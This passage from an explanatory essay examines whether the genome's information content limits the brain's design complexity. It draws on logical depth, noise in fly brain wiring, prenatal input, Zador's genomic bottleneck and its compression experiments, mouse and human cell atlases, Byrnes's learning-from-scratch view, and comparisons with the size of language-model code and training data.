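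### Growth by itself

The interactions among cells that Myers described do produce new structure, but the inequality has no term for growth. When every step follows from the state before it, someone who has the starting state and the rules needs to know only how many steps to run. Nine months, counted in billionths of a second, is a 55-bit number, or seven bytes.

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together at each tick of a clock, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In Rule 110 the cells form a row, and each is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on the cell to its left, the cell itself and the cell to its right, which can have eight combinations of values:

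| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary, and it is the whole rule, in eight bits. In words, a cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if all three cells are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. From a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first eight rows are:

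```
       1
      11
     111
    1101
   11111
  110001
 1110011
11010111
```

Each row is one cell longer than the last, so 2,000 rows have about two million cells and take up 250,000 bytes. By then the picture has triangles of many sizes, and small shapes that drift across a regular background, collide and sometimes turn into other shapes. This Python program, 64 characters long, prints all of it:

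```
x=1
for i in range(2000):print(f"{x:b}");x=(x|2*x)&~(x&2*x&x//2)
```

The collisions are interactions of the kind Myers described, because each cell's behaviour depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. But the collisions add nothing to the description length.

Nobody can tell the outcome just by looking at the eight-bit rule, though. Stephen Wolfram, who made these automata famous, found by running this one that it settles into repetition after 2,780 rows. Matthew Cook later proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can. This means no method can answer every question about where a starting row will lead.

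The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger's *The Self-Assembling Brain* includes a debate on this question between fictional researchers. A geneticist asks how a neural network could contain anything that was not already in the genes if the environment contributed nothing. An AI researcher replies that a mutation can have the same outcome every time and still be unpredictable, because the only way to find the outcome is to run the whole process. Both are right, because a process can add no information and still have an outcome that can't be predicted without running it.

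Hiesinger does not always distinguish the length of a full list of the brain's connections from the brain's description length. In an interview for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he criticised AI researchers who think a billion bytes of genome is so little that everything must be learned, and said that growth can produce "much much more information". Growth can make the full list much longer than the genome, but it cannot do the same for the description length unless noise or input makes up the difference.

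Researchers have begun to test whether rules like these can produce real wiring. Cognizant, a technology company, describes an automaton trained to reproduce data on the paths of nerve fibres in the mouse brain. The researchers then compared the automaton's internal states with gene activity at the same places in the brain. A good match would make it more plausible that a compact rule wires the mouse brain, though many different rules might fit the same data.

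### Short to state and long to unfold

An embryo becomes more organised as it grows, but description length doesn't measure this increase. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Charles Bennett (2012) rejects description length as a measure of organisation because it is highest for the results of coin tosses. He prefers to measure how much computation it takes to produce a thing from a nearly minimal description, which he calls logical depth. *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* defines this informally as the number of steps between a thing and its plausible origin.

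Formally, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary. Row 2,000 of the automaton, for instance, has 2,000 cells. A program could print them quickly from a stored list, but the list alone takes 250 bytes. A program a quarter of that size can produce the row, but only by computing about two million cells. If no program is both short and quick, the row is deep, because every quick program is well over a thousand bits longer than a slower one could be.

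Bennett imagines adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile broth. The flask's energy hardly changes, but its contents become far deeper, because the bacterium's DNA contains evidence of a very long evolution. The descendants that fill the flask add almost no depth, because copying is quick. By Bennett's measure, a fertilised egg is already very deep, and the brain that grows from it need not be much deeper.

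Relative depth fits Myers's complaint better. Bennett calls an object Y deep relative to X if every nearly minimal program for computing Y from X runs slowly. In these terms, Myers was claiming that the brain is deep relative to the genome. That is very plausible, given how much chemistry a computer would have to simulate, but unproven. Bennett notes that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that nobody can prove one shallow.

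Myers was right about the seed if by complexity he meant depth, which is how long the seed takes to unfold. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes could be exactly correct without measuring that. But Kurzweil's claim was about description length, and Myers said he was answering it on its own terms and understood information theory better than Kurzweil did.

### Chance in the wiring

Noise adds a great many bits. The best evidence that they matter to an animal comes from fruit flies. *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of individual differences, credits Linneweber and colleagues with the first causal demonstration that random variation in brain wiring makes animals behave differently from one another.

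They studied the dorsal cluster neurons, which belong to the fly's visual system. Each one sends a fibre to one of two areas on the opposite side of the brain, the medulla or the lobula. Neighbouring cells inhibit one another as they develop, and each fibre's destination is random. Across 103 flies, the number of these neurons ranged from 22 to 68, and the number reaching the medulla ranged from 6 to 23.

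The researchers also watched each fly walk back and forth between two black stripes that it couldn't reach because water surrounded the platform. Some flies kept to a narrow, straight path and others wandered widely. Each fly's habit was stable from day to day, with a correlation of about 0.75 between tests. Flies did not pass the habit to their offspring, and it varied as much in a strain inbred for 20 generations as in ordinary flies. Flies whose medulla wiring differed more between left and right kept to narrower paths (the correlation between this difference and path width was −0.67). That correlation vanished when the researchers silenced the neurons with a toxin. Flies with a wide path walked straighter after the researchers made their view lopsided in another way, by depriving one eye of vision.

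The fly results support two points Myers made about human neurons, that individual differences in wiring matter and that the genome does not specify them. They also show that recording random choices can take more information than the genome holds. About a quarter of these fly neurons go to the medulla, so recording one neuron's choice takes about 0.81 bits on average. If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain made a single random choice at those odds, a list of the results would fill 8.7 billion bytes, eleven times the size of the uncompressed genome.

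Hardly any of this is design, because the genome only has to set the probabilities. Bennett makes a related point about the history of the earth. If a deterministic generator of random-looking numbers had replaced every chance event, the resulting living things would have a very short description but be about as deep as the real ones. Similarly, someone simulating an embryo could replace its chance events with the output of such a generator, seeded with a few bytes, and expect a good brain, though not one that matches any particular person's.

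Chance could supply design only if working brains were rare outcomes and development happened to produce one. If one outcome in 2ⁿ works, chance supplies n bits. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of fly neurons that send fibres to one structure on the right side of the brain in about 95 per cent of flies, and to both sides in the rest. Even if only the usual arrangement worked, chance would have supplied just 0.07 bits. Many human embryos die early, but if as few as three conceptions in ten led to a working brain, chance would still supply less than two bits.

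The amount of noise is partly inherited. Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, examined neurons that help to control the fly's body. Those in the middle segment of the thorax varied much more between flies than their counterparts in other segments, and the difference depended on the activity of the gene Ultrabithorax in those neurons. Old laboratory strains were also more variable, and more sensitive to temperature, than strains recently taken from the wild. Kurzweil had supposed this when he described modules that vary at random within limits set by the genome, although temperature also affects those limits.

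### What reaches a fetus

Input from outside the genome is a more serious objection to the genome bound, because it could contribute design as well as bits. Much of what a mother supplies is fuel and material, and some of it is as essential as any gene. A severe shortage of iodine in pregnancy, for example, can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability, because the fetus needs iodine to make the thyroid hormone that its brain needs to develop. But an essential substance can carry little information. A weekly record of the levels of a thousand substances in the mother's blood, at one byte each, would fill 40,000 bytes over 40 weeks, less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's 50 million.

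Biologists call factors that determine what a cell does instructive, and factors that merely let it happen permissive. Hiesinger (2020), in *Brain wiring with composite instructions*, argued that the difference is a matter of degree. His main example is netrin, which textbooks present as a molecule that attracts growing nerve fibres to a target in the spinal cord. More than twenty years after the first experiments, researchers found that removing netrin from the target alone made little difference. Removing it along the route sent fibres astray, as one would expect if netrin were a permissive growth factor. Hiesinger concluded that molecules provide context for one another and that the instruction lies in their combination. For instance, how sharply a fibre turns depends on both an attractant and the fibre's speed, and the attractant does nothing if the fibre isn't growing.

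If he is right, there may be no way to say how much of an instruction is due to the genes and how much to the surroundings, just as nobody can say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The inequality would still hold because it only adds up the descriptions of the factors, without assigning each a share of the effect, and a width and a height are still enough to describe the rectangle's area.

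Some prenatal input plainly does instruct the brain. In a study reported in 1986, Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked pregnant women to read a story aloud every day for the last six weeks before birth. Their newborns could choose between recordings by changing how they sucked on a teat, and they tended to choose the familiar story, so their brains had retained something of its sound. But this is learned content, even though it arrives before birth. Children born deaf hear no speech in the womb, yet they acquire a sign language much as other children acquire speech, when the people around them use one, so the brain's capacity for language can't depend on what it hears before birth.

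Much of the activity that shapes the brain before birth comes from inside it. In the early 1990s, Markus Meister, Carla Shatz and colleagues placed retinas from fetal cats and newborn ferrets, animals too young to see, on a grid of electrodes and recorded waves of firing that swept across the tissue. The waves make neighbouring cells fire together, as objects will once the animal can see, because the image of an object also covers neighbouring cells.

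Shatz and Michael Stryker had already tested whether such activity matters. In the fetal cat, fibres from the two eyes overlap at first in the part of the thalamus that relays vision to the cortex, and later sort into separate layers. Shatz and Stryker infused that region with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing, during the two weeks when the sorting normally happens, and the fibres stayed mixed. It is less clear whether the pattern of the waves instructs the fibres or whether any firing lets them separate. In 2003, Andrew Huberman and colleagues reported that the layers formed normally in ferrets even after the team had disrupted the waves by killing the cells that coordinate them.

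Retinal waves don't change the limit that the genome sets on the complexity of the brain's design. The waves exercise the embryo's circuits, but they start in the retina, which the embryo builds for itself, so they count as a product of the genome and noise, not as outside input.

After birth, the eyes do provide outside input, and Novella was right that the visual cortex needs it. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for two to three months. In a normal cat, about four-fifths of the cells in the primary visual cortex respond to both eyes. In these kittens, hardly any responded to the closed eye after it was reopened. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. When Wiesel and Hubel closed both of a kitten's eyes, more than half of the cells still responded to light, so a lack of input alone did not explain the damage. With only one eye closed,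 the open eye had apparently taken over connections that the closed eye would otherwise have kept.

A kitten's eyes take in a huge number of bits, but its visual cortex develops normally in almost any ordinary surroundings, provided that both eyes can see. The argument about luck therefore applies again. If most surroundings lead to a working visual cortex, the description of the design has to mention that the animal needs ordinary light in both eyes, but not what the animal saw. Surroundings would supply much of the design only if the kitten needed to see a very special sequence of sights. That seems unlikely, since millions of kittens grow up with working vision in places as different as barns, flats and laboratories.

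### Where the software comes from

The input term also shows the flaw in Myers's comparison to an Intel processor. *Halo: Reach* comes from outside the computer, on a disc, so a description of the computer with the game installed must include the disc's contents.

No comparable disc goes into a fetus, yet a newborn can breathe, suck, cry and turn its eyes towards a face. Hiesinger gives the example of a spider, which, as TechTalks quotes him, "does not learn how to weave a web". The ability to weave a web would count as software under Myers's analogy, and the spider has it from the start. If that ability didn't come from outside, the spider's genome and decoder must account for it, so a measurement of the genome already includes the genome's part.

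### Blueprint or recipe

Several metaphors for the genome amount to claims about which term in the inequality is large. Mitchell and Cheney compare them in *The Genomic Code* (2024). Like Rennie, they reject the blueprint metaphor because a blueprint's parts correspond to parts of the building. They add that a blueprint contains no instructions for building anything and leaves no room for the variation found even among genetically identical animals.

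A genome can be large enough to hold a blueprint of a very small nervous system. *A critique of pure learning* says the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could encode a table of every connection among its 302 neurons. The worm has about 7,000 synapses, and naming the two neurons at each takes less than 17 bits, so the table would fill about 14,000 bytes of a 25-million-byte genome. This shows that the genome has room for the table, not that the worm stores its wiring that way. The mouse genome is too small for such a table. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of the mouse brain's connections would take ten trillion bytes, roughly 15,000 times the size of the mouse's uncompressed genome.

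*Constructive connectomics* suggests how a small genome could produce a complex brain through growth. When a cell divides, its descendants tend to stay near one another and use similar genes, which leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain. Growing fibres can follow these gradients, so the embryo makes its own map as it grows. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, similarly argue against the idea that each neuron carries a molecular address for its partners to find. They think simple rules for forming patterns could be enough to ensure specific connections.

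A recipe is a much better comparison, and its parts match the terms of the inequality almost one for one. The written recipe is the genome, the chemistry of baking is part of the decoder, the ingredients and the oven's heat are input, and the exact arrangement of bubbles in the crumb is noise. Mitchell and Cheney stress that a recipe does not have to encode chemistry or physics, and that no cook can bake the same cake twice. The comparison also shows why the word "design" caused so much trouble. The shape of a cake is not written in its recipe, yet nobody would say that the cake's design contains much more information than the recipe.

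### Program or data

Myers's slogan that the genome is data and not the program had a precedent in the scholarly literature. In *The cellular computer DNA*, Atlan and Koppel (1990) questioned the phrase "genetic program" and considered treating DNA as data for a network of reactions spread throughout the cell. They thought the most likely picture was an intermediate one, in which the network reads the DNA and its output slowly changes which parts of the DNA are active, which in turn changes the network. *Genome Informatics* (2006) builds on their comparison, describing DNA as a storage medium that cellular networks read, and gives an essential role to DNA outside the genes.

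Atlan and Koppel made the question precise with a measure called sophistication. The measure relies on dividing a shortest description of an object into a program, which captures the object's regularities, and data, which supply the details that follow no pattern. Sophistication is the size of the smallest program that allows this division without making the whole description longer. A random string has almost no sophistication, because its program can just copy the data. A string of a million identical letters also has almost none, because a very short program can generate it.

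Sophistication separates the rules that make a newborn's brain a human brain, which Kurzweil wanted to count, from the accidents of its wiring, which he didn't. The rules would be the program, and the accidents would be data. Kurzweil's claim is then that the program can be no larger than roughly the size of the genome, plus a small allowance for the decoder and for the input that every fetus needs. This is a better statement of the genome bound than the one in his letter.

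On this measure, the genome counts towards the program even if it is data for the cell. This is consistent because the boundary between a program and its data makes no difference to a computer. If someone moves a table of numbers from a program into a separate file, the program becomes shorter, the file becomes longer, and the total stays about the same. Myers could therefore call the genome data instead of a program without changing the limit.

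Susan Oyama, whose *The Ontogeny of Information* appeared in 1985, would have objected to the terms of the argument. She held that the information guiding development arises through development itself rather than being stored in the genes, because a stretch of DNA makes a particular difference only in a particular cell, at a particular time and in particular surroundings. Mitchell and Cheney describe developmental systems theory, which grew from such work, as treating the genome as one resource the organism draws on, along with the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. The theory gives none of these a privileged place. Mitchell and Cheney find this more even-handed than the idea of a program but "decidedly vague".

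Oyama's point about causes is sound, since DNA does nothing without a cell, but it doesn't show that the causes contribute equal amounts of information. A cloning experiment partly separated them in 2003, when researchers in the United States put the nuclei of skin cells from a banteng, a wild ox from South-East Asia, into cows' eggs and implanted the embryos in cows. The surviving calf was a banteng and grew up in a zoo. It had the cytoplasm of a cow's egg and gestated in a cow, so nearly all of the difference between the two species must lie in the DNA of the nucleus. The experiment doesn't measure how much information the eggs of cows and bantengs have in common, and embryos usually fail when the two species are much less closely related, so Oyama's defenders can still ask how much the egg contributes.

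Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is a generative model of the organism. They compare it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images, for example of horses, into a short code and to turn the code back into images. Once trained, it can produce pictures of horses that never existed. In their comparison, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the code, and development turns the code into an animal. Genes, like the numbers in the network's code, act together on many traits at once.

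The analogy accounts well for noise. An autoencoder of this kind makes a different horse each time because it picks its code at random from a range. In embryos, the randomness arises while the code is being read. In both cases, the variation stays within limits that make almost every result a viable member of its kind. Mitchell and Cheney call noise an essential part of the system, though they list whether it is "a feature or a bug" among their open questions.

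Taken literally, the analogy would support Myers on the size of the design. The code for one picture may be a few hundred numbers, while the network that decodes it has millions, which contain most of what the system has learned about horses. Someone who measured only the code would conclude that horses are extremely simple. If an embryo worked this way, Kurzweil's 50 million bytes would be the short code and the cell would contain the rest.

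But Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo differs crucially from an artificial decoder because it has to build its own decoders as it develops. Each new type of cell reads the DNA in a new way, using proteins that the DNA specifies. Even the proteins already in the egg and the chemical marks on its DNA came from the previous generation's genome. An artificial decoder gets its millions of numbers from training on pictures, whereas an embryo's only comparable sources of information outside the genome are physics and whatever the egg passes on that no genome specifies. Mitchell and Cheney don't estimate how much these sources contribute. They leave open how much of development the physics of cells and tissues accounts for, and how the genome constrains that physics.

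## How much must be built in and how much can be learned

Kurzweil and Myers agreed that brains learn, so the genome only has to specify what a brain needs to start learning and keep learning. The length of that design depends on how much of an animal's ability is inborn. An infant with only a general capacity to learn might need a short one. Every skill present at birth adds to the design, which has to fit in the genome.

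### The wiring sum

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, set out the arithmetic in 2019 in *A critique of pure learning*. He assumed that a human brain has 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. To name the neuron on the far side of one synapse, a list has to pick one out of 10^11, which takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore takes

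10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 460 trillion bytes. That is 600,000 times what one copy of the genome can hold. Zador called the mismatch the genomic bottleneck and put it at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly higher than his own figures give.

The list could be shortened. The order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 8.5 bits per synapse. If every target were among the nearest million neurons, naming one would take 20 bits instead of 37. Even with both savings, the list would be nearly 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

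A connection that the genome doesn't list can follow from a general rule, arise by chance or form through learning. Chance and learning both take little genetic information to specify, because an instruction to connect neurons at random and then adjust the connections is as short for a trillion neurons as for a thousand. So the genome's limited capacity alone isn't enough to conclude that much of the brain's organisation is inborn.

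### What animals can do at birth

Zador thought that much of animals' ability must come from compact wiring rules, because many animals behave competently before they have had time to learn. A spider can hunt from birth, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Artificial networks of the time needed far more training, and Zador mentioned one that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many.

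Children also see an enormous amount that nobody labels, and Zador acknowledged that evolution might have produced a very good method of learning from it. But a better method wouldn't help an animal that has to cope within hours of birth.

His best evidence came from deer mice. Two closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice of one species raised by foster mothers of the other still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This rules out learning from the mother's example more clearly than a colt's early steps do.

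Zador also gave an evolutionary reason for abilities to be innate. Suppose one species reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species will outcompete the rival, because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it raises adult performance or when surroundings change too fast for evolution to keep up. An animal that eats fruit could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

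Inborn structure and learning often work together. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, has cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and together these cells form a map of its surroundings. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity is inborn, but the map itself depends on where they go.

Zador's conclusion that most animal behaviour is inborn is convincing for insects but much less so for people, whom he called an outlier because they spend so long learning. He was closer to Kurzweil than to Myers on the size of the brain's design, because he thought evolution had compressed everything inborn into wiring rules in the genome.

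He suggested that the bottleneck helps, because a small genome has no room for quirks and favours rules that work widely. He noted that human DNA could have been much longer, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences. Natural selection can protect only so many meaningful letters from mutation, however long the genome is, so the limit may be unavoidable rather than useful.

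### Generating a network from a small one

Zador's laboratory then tested whether a short description can produce a network that works without practice. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) paired the large artificial network that did each task with a much smaller one that represented the genome. The small network took the binary labels of two neurons in the large one and calculated the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons generated all the large network's weights.

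They briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. In the simplest experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. Then they measured how well the large network performed with the weights the small one had generated, before any further training.

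| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small network | Compression | Correct before practice | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | about 15,000 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, performance fell to that level, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the large network had 3.3 million weights and played almost as well when they were generated from fewer than a thousand numbers.

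These compression factors are high partly because the large networks were oversized. A much simpler program for the digits, which adds up weighted pixels, has 7,850 numbers and gets about 92 per cent right. The 322-fold compression is relative to a network of 636,010 numbers, and relative to the simpler program it is only about fourfold. All the tasks were also tiny by a brain's standards. In *DNA to AI*, the laboratory's press release, Diamond put the genome's compression at 400,000-fold and said that technology could not yet match it.

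The experiments gave less support to Zador's idea that inborn structure speeds up learning. On the photographs, a generated network started with higher accuracy but then followed the same learning curve as one started from random weights. On pictures of clothing, a network generated from the digits learned slightly more slowly than a random one. Compression did help when the researchers reused only the early layers of the photograph network, which detect simple features, to read house numbers. With a generated first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 with a directly copied first layer.

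The best support for the idea that a bottleneck removes quirks came from a simulated cheetah. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide on its back. After fivefold compression, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledged that evolution doesn't work the way their method does. Their small network copied what the large one had learned, whereas animals don't write what they learn back into their DNA. The results show that short descriptions of competent networks exist for these tasks, but not that evolution could find equivalent ones for a brain.

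Others have come closer to biology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the small network gives a range for each weight and the value is picked at random from that range. In 2022, Christoph Stöckl and colleagues did not specify individual connections at all. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) recounts that they let simulated evolution adjust only the probability that one type of cell connects to another nearby, which is the kind of rule an embryo could follow, and got networks that could control movement without training.

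*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grows networks from a compact artificial genome. These networks were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. Only 65 of the random networks were competent, so the ratio is uncertain, and the two groups also differed in how their connection strengths varied. The experiment did not test networks built from other compact descriptions, so the advantage may not come from growth itself.

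### Cell types and wiring maps

If wiring rules refer to cell types, the number of types gives a rough idea of how many rules a brain needs. In 2010 nobody had a complete count. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, based on which genes are active in each of millions of cells. Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells into 5,322 groups, which they also combined into 338 larger groups and 34 still larger ones. The same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues found 3,313 groups in the human brain. A person doesn't necessarily have fewer types than a mouse, because the teams sampled the brains differently and had to decide how finely to divide the cells.

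Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the parts of the brain with the most neurons do not have the most cell types. The cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions, each repeat largely the same types with modest local variations. The greatest variety is deep in the brain, including in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing. Most small regions there have types of their own.

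For most of the brain's volume, this supports Kurzweil's claim about repeated modules. It also supports Novella's warning against treating one region as typical, though the irregular regions are different from the ones he worried about. He doubted that the areas for abstract thought were as repetitive as the primary visual cortex, but their cells turn out to be much alike. Biologists had also expected more variety there. According to Chen and Macosko, Richard Masland once estimated that the cortex might have 1,000 cell types.

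Similar cells don't guarantee similar wiring, however. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, the project Zador had looked forward to in 2019. The map covers more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues traced the connections of over 1,300 neurons in one column of it and found that many inhibitory cells, which quieten others, connect to particular types of cell and not to others within reach. The wiring rules must therefore be more detailed than an instruction to connect to nearby cells, though a preference of one type for another is still a compact rule.

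Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons in the same mouse are more likely to connect if they respond to similar features of what the animal sees, both within the primary visual cortex and between it and other visual areas. The genome may have little to do with this pattern, since the same preference emerged through learning in artificial networks that the team trained on a simple task. The mouse was an adult that had been using its eyes for weeks, so researchers can't tell from its map which connections growth produced and which experience selected.

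As a rough estimate, if each of 5,322 cell types connected to 50 others, a table of the connection rules would take about 700,000 bytes. This allows 13 bits to name each partner and a byte to record how likely the connection is. The total is less than 3 per cent of the 25 million bytes that Kurzweil allowed for the brain, but it excludes the instructions for making each type, and nobody knows the real number of partners. If every type connected to every other, at a byte per pair, the table would take 28 million bytes, slightly more than Kurzweil's allowance.

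### Learning from scratch under inborn drives

Zador discussed inborn ability as a property of whole brains. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that this misses the most important division within them. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay he last revised in January 2026, he argues that the signals from the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum at first help the animal no more often than chance would. These regions make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. In his view, any useful behaviour that a newborn shows without learning has to come from the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

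Byrnes distinguishes this from a blank slate. The regions that learn from scratch have no inborn skills, but they do have inborn rules for changing connections, settings such as how fast to learn, and a plan of which areas connect to which. He uses the hippocampus as a model for the other regions because a memory system is very useful even though it starts out empty.

The small remainder is intricate, and in *Two subsystems* Byrnes compares it to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that handle specific requirements one by one, such as which forms must accompany a tax return from Texas. The brain's equivalents would include getting goosebumps in the cold, the sequence of muscles for vomiting, and a fear of heights. Some of these circuits also send rewards to the regions that learn. A squirrel and a person might have much the same learning rules but end up very different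 because the squirrel finds it rewarding to bury nuts and the person finds it rewarding to win respect.

This division explains why mammals process vision twice. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which might be a bird. Evolution could not have wired that reaction to cells in the visual cortex, because the mouse's learning determines which of those cells come to represent birds. The reaction uses a separate visual centre in the brainstem, where development puts the same kind of detector in the same place in every mouse.

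It is harder to see how a fixed circuit could make a person fear something it can't detect, such as the news that a spider is on their back. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explained Byrnes's answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. An inborn circuit makes people flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another part of the brain, perhaps the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from the cortical activity just before it. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, that concept predicts the flinch, so the word "spider" alone can set off the fear. The genome has to specify the flinch and the predictor, but not the concept of spiders.

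Some of the evidence for Byrnes's view is good. Newborn kittens that had their cortex removed grew up able to walk, eat, groom themselves and explore, so much of a cat's basic behaviour doesn't require a cortex. Around 1990 Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted the fibres from newborn ferrets' eyes towards the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, though in a less orderly arrangement. If one region can take over another's job by receiving its input, the two probably learn in similar ways.

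Byrnes also cites the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells as evidence for learning. These cells seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, and the wiring of similar cells differs between genetically identical fruit flies. Any part of the brain that receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean.

Experiments with faces are less clear. Zador cited evidence that monkeys with no experience of faces still prefer to look at them. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see a face and found no such preference. The monkeys also didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces, though they did develop patches for other things. This fits Byrnes's account of the cortex, but his account could also explain Zador's evidence by attributing the preference to the brainstem.

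That flexibility is a weakness. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found in the 1970s that newborn monkeys' visual cortex already has an orderly arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles. Byrnes can say that the cortex was learning in the womb, perhaps from waves of activity in the retina. This may be true, but it means that useful organisation at birth doesn't count against him unless someone also shows that it wasn't learned earlier. He says the biggest reason for his confidence is that the assumption has kept leading him to satisfying explanations, which is hard for anyone else to check.

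Chen and Macosko adopted Byrnes's division to explain the atlases. They argue that evolution enlarges the learning regions by making more copies of the same cells, and extends the other regions by adding new cell types for new problems. Their support for his view is not independent, because they thank him for the idea and for help with the writing. One of the mouse atlases also came from their own laboratories, though they report the same pattern in the other teams' atlases.

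Learning from scratch doesn't by itself make the design short. Byrnes says that 50,000 very different learning rules in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch. His case for a short design also depends on his claim that the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm with different settings. The atlases and the ferret experiments support that claim better than anything Kurzweil could cite in 2010.

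### Code, weights and data

Artificial systems offer separate evidence about how much a learner needs at the start. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its programmers can say exactly how much code they wrote. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a complete set of programs for training a small chatbot and talking to it. The code has about 8,300 lines, or 330,000 characters. The basic version trains a model of 561 million numbers on about 54 billion characters of text. The trained model takes up over 6,000 times as much space as the code, and the training text over 160,000 times as much.

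Larger systems are more lopsided. The companies that build them seldom publish the training code, but some report the number of weights and the amount of training data. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with about a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that such models process. GLM-5, from February 2026, is the work of another Chinese company, Z.ai. It has about 744 billion weights and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters, so its training data came to roughly 115 trillion bytes. The table compares these figures with those for a child.

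| Learner | Program or inborn design | Trained result | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 2025 | 330,000 bytes | 2.2 billion bytes | 54 billion bytes |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Not public | 1 trillion bytes | About 60 trillion bytes |
| GLM-5, 2026 | Not public | 1.5 trillion bytes | About 115 trillion bytes |
| A child of four | 25 million bytes, by Kurzweil's estimate | 460 trillion bytes, as a list of connections | About 100 trillion bytes through the eyes |

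The figure for nanochat's code excludes PyTorch, a library with millions of lines that the code relies on, much as a genome leaves out the cell. But nearly all of PyTorch exists to make the calculations fast and to run them on many kinds of machine. In February 2026 Karpathy published a program of about 200 lines of plain Python that uses no library and trains a tiny model to make up names. He described everything beyond it as a matter of efficiency. With unlimited time, the same few thousand bytes would train a much larger model on more text.

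A learning program can therefore be far shorter than 25 million bytes and still produce abilities that nobody knew how to write down. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that only a machine structured like a brain would match human capacities. Language models have since passed a four-year-old at both, with a wiring plan based very little on the brain's. This strengthens ewjordan's view that an equally able program need not copy the brain's design, and weakens any argument that general ability requires a long program.

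It doesn't follow that 330,000 bytes specify an intelligent system. The inequality for a growing brain has a counterpart here:

K(trained model) ≤ K(code) + K(text) + K(random start) + k

A short random-number generator can supply the starting weights, so nearly all the information in the trained weights comes from the text. People wrote that text, and it contains their explanations, proofs, arguments and corrections and reflects their judgement of what was worth writing down. If the same program read 100 trillion bytes of weather measurements, it might become very good at predicting weather, but nobody could hold a conversation with it. The people who wrote the text have already done for the model some of what inborn drives do for a child, such as directing attention to speech and to other people.

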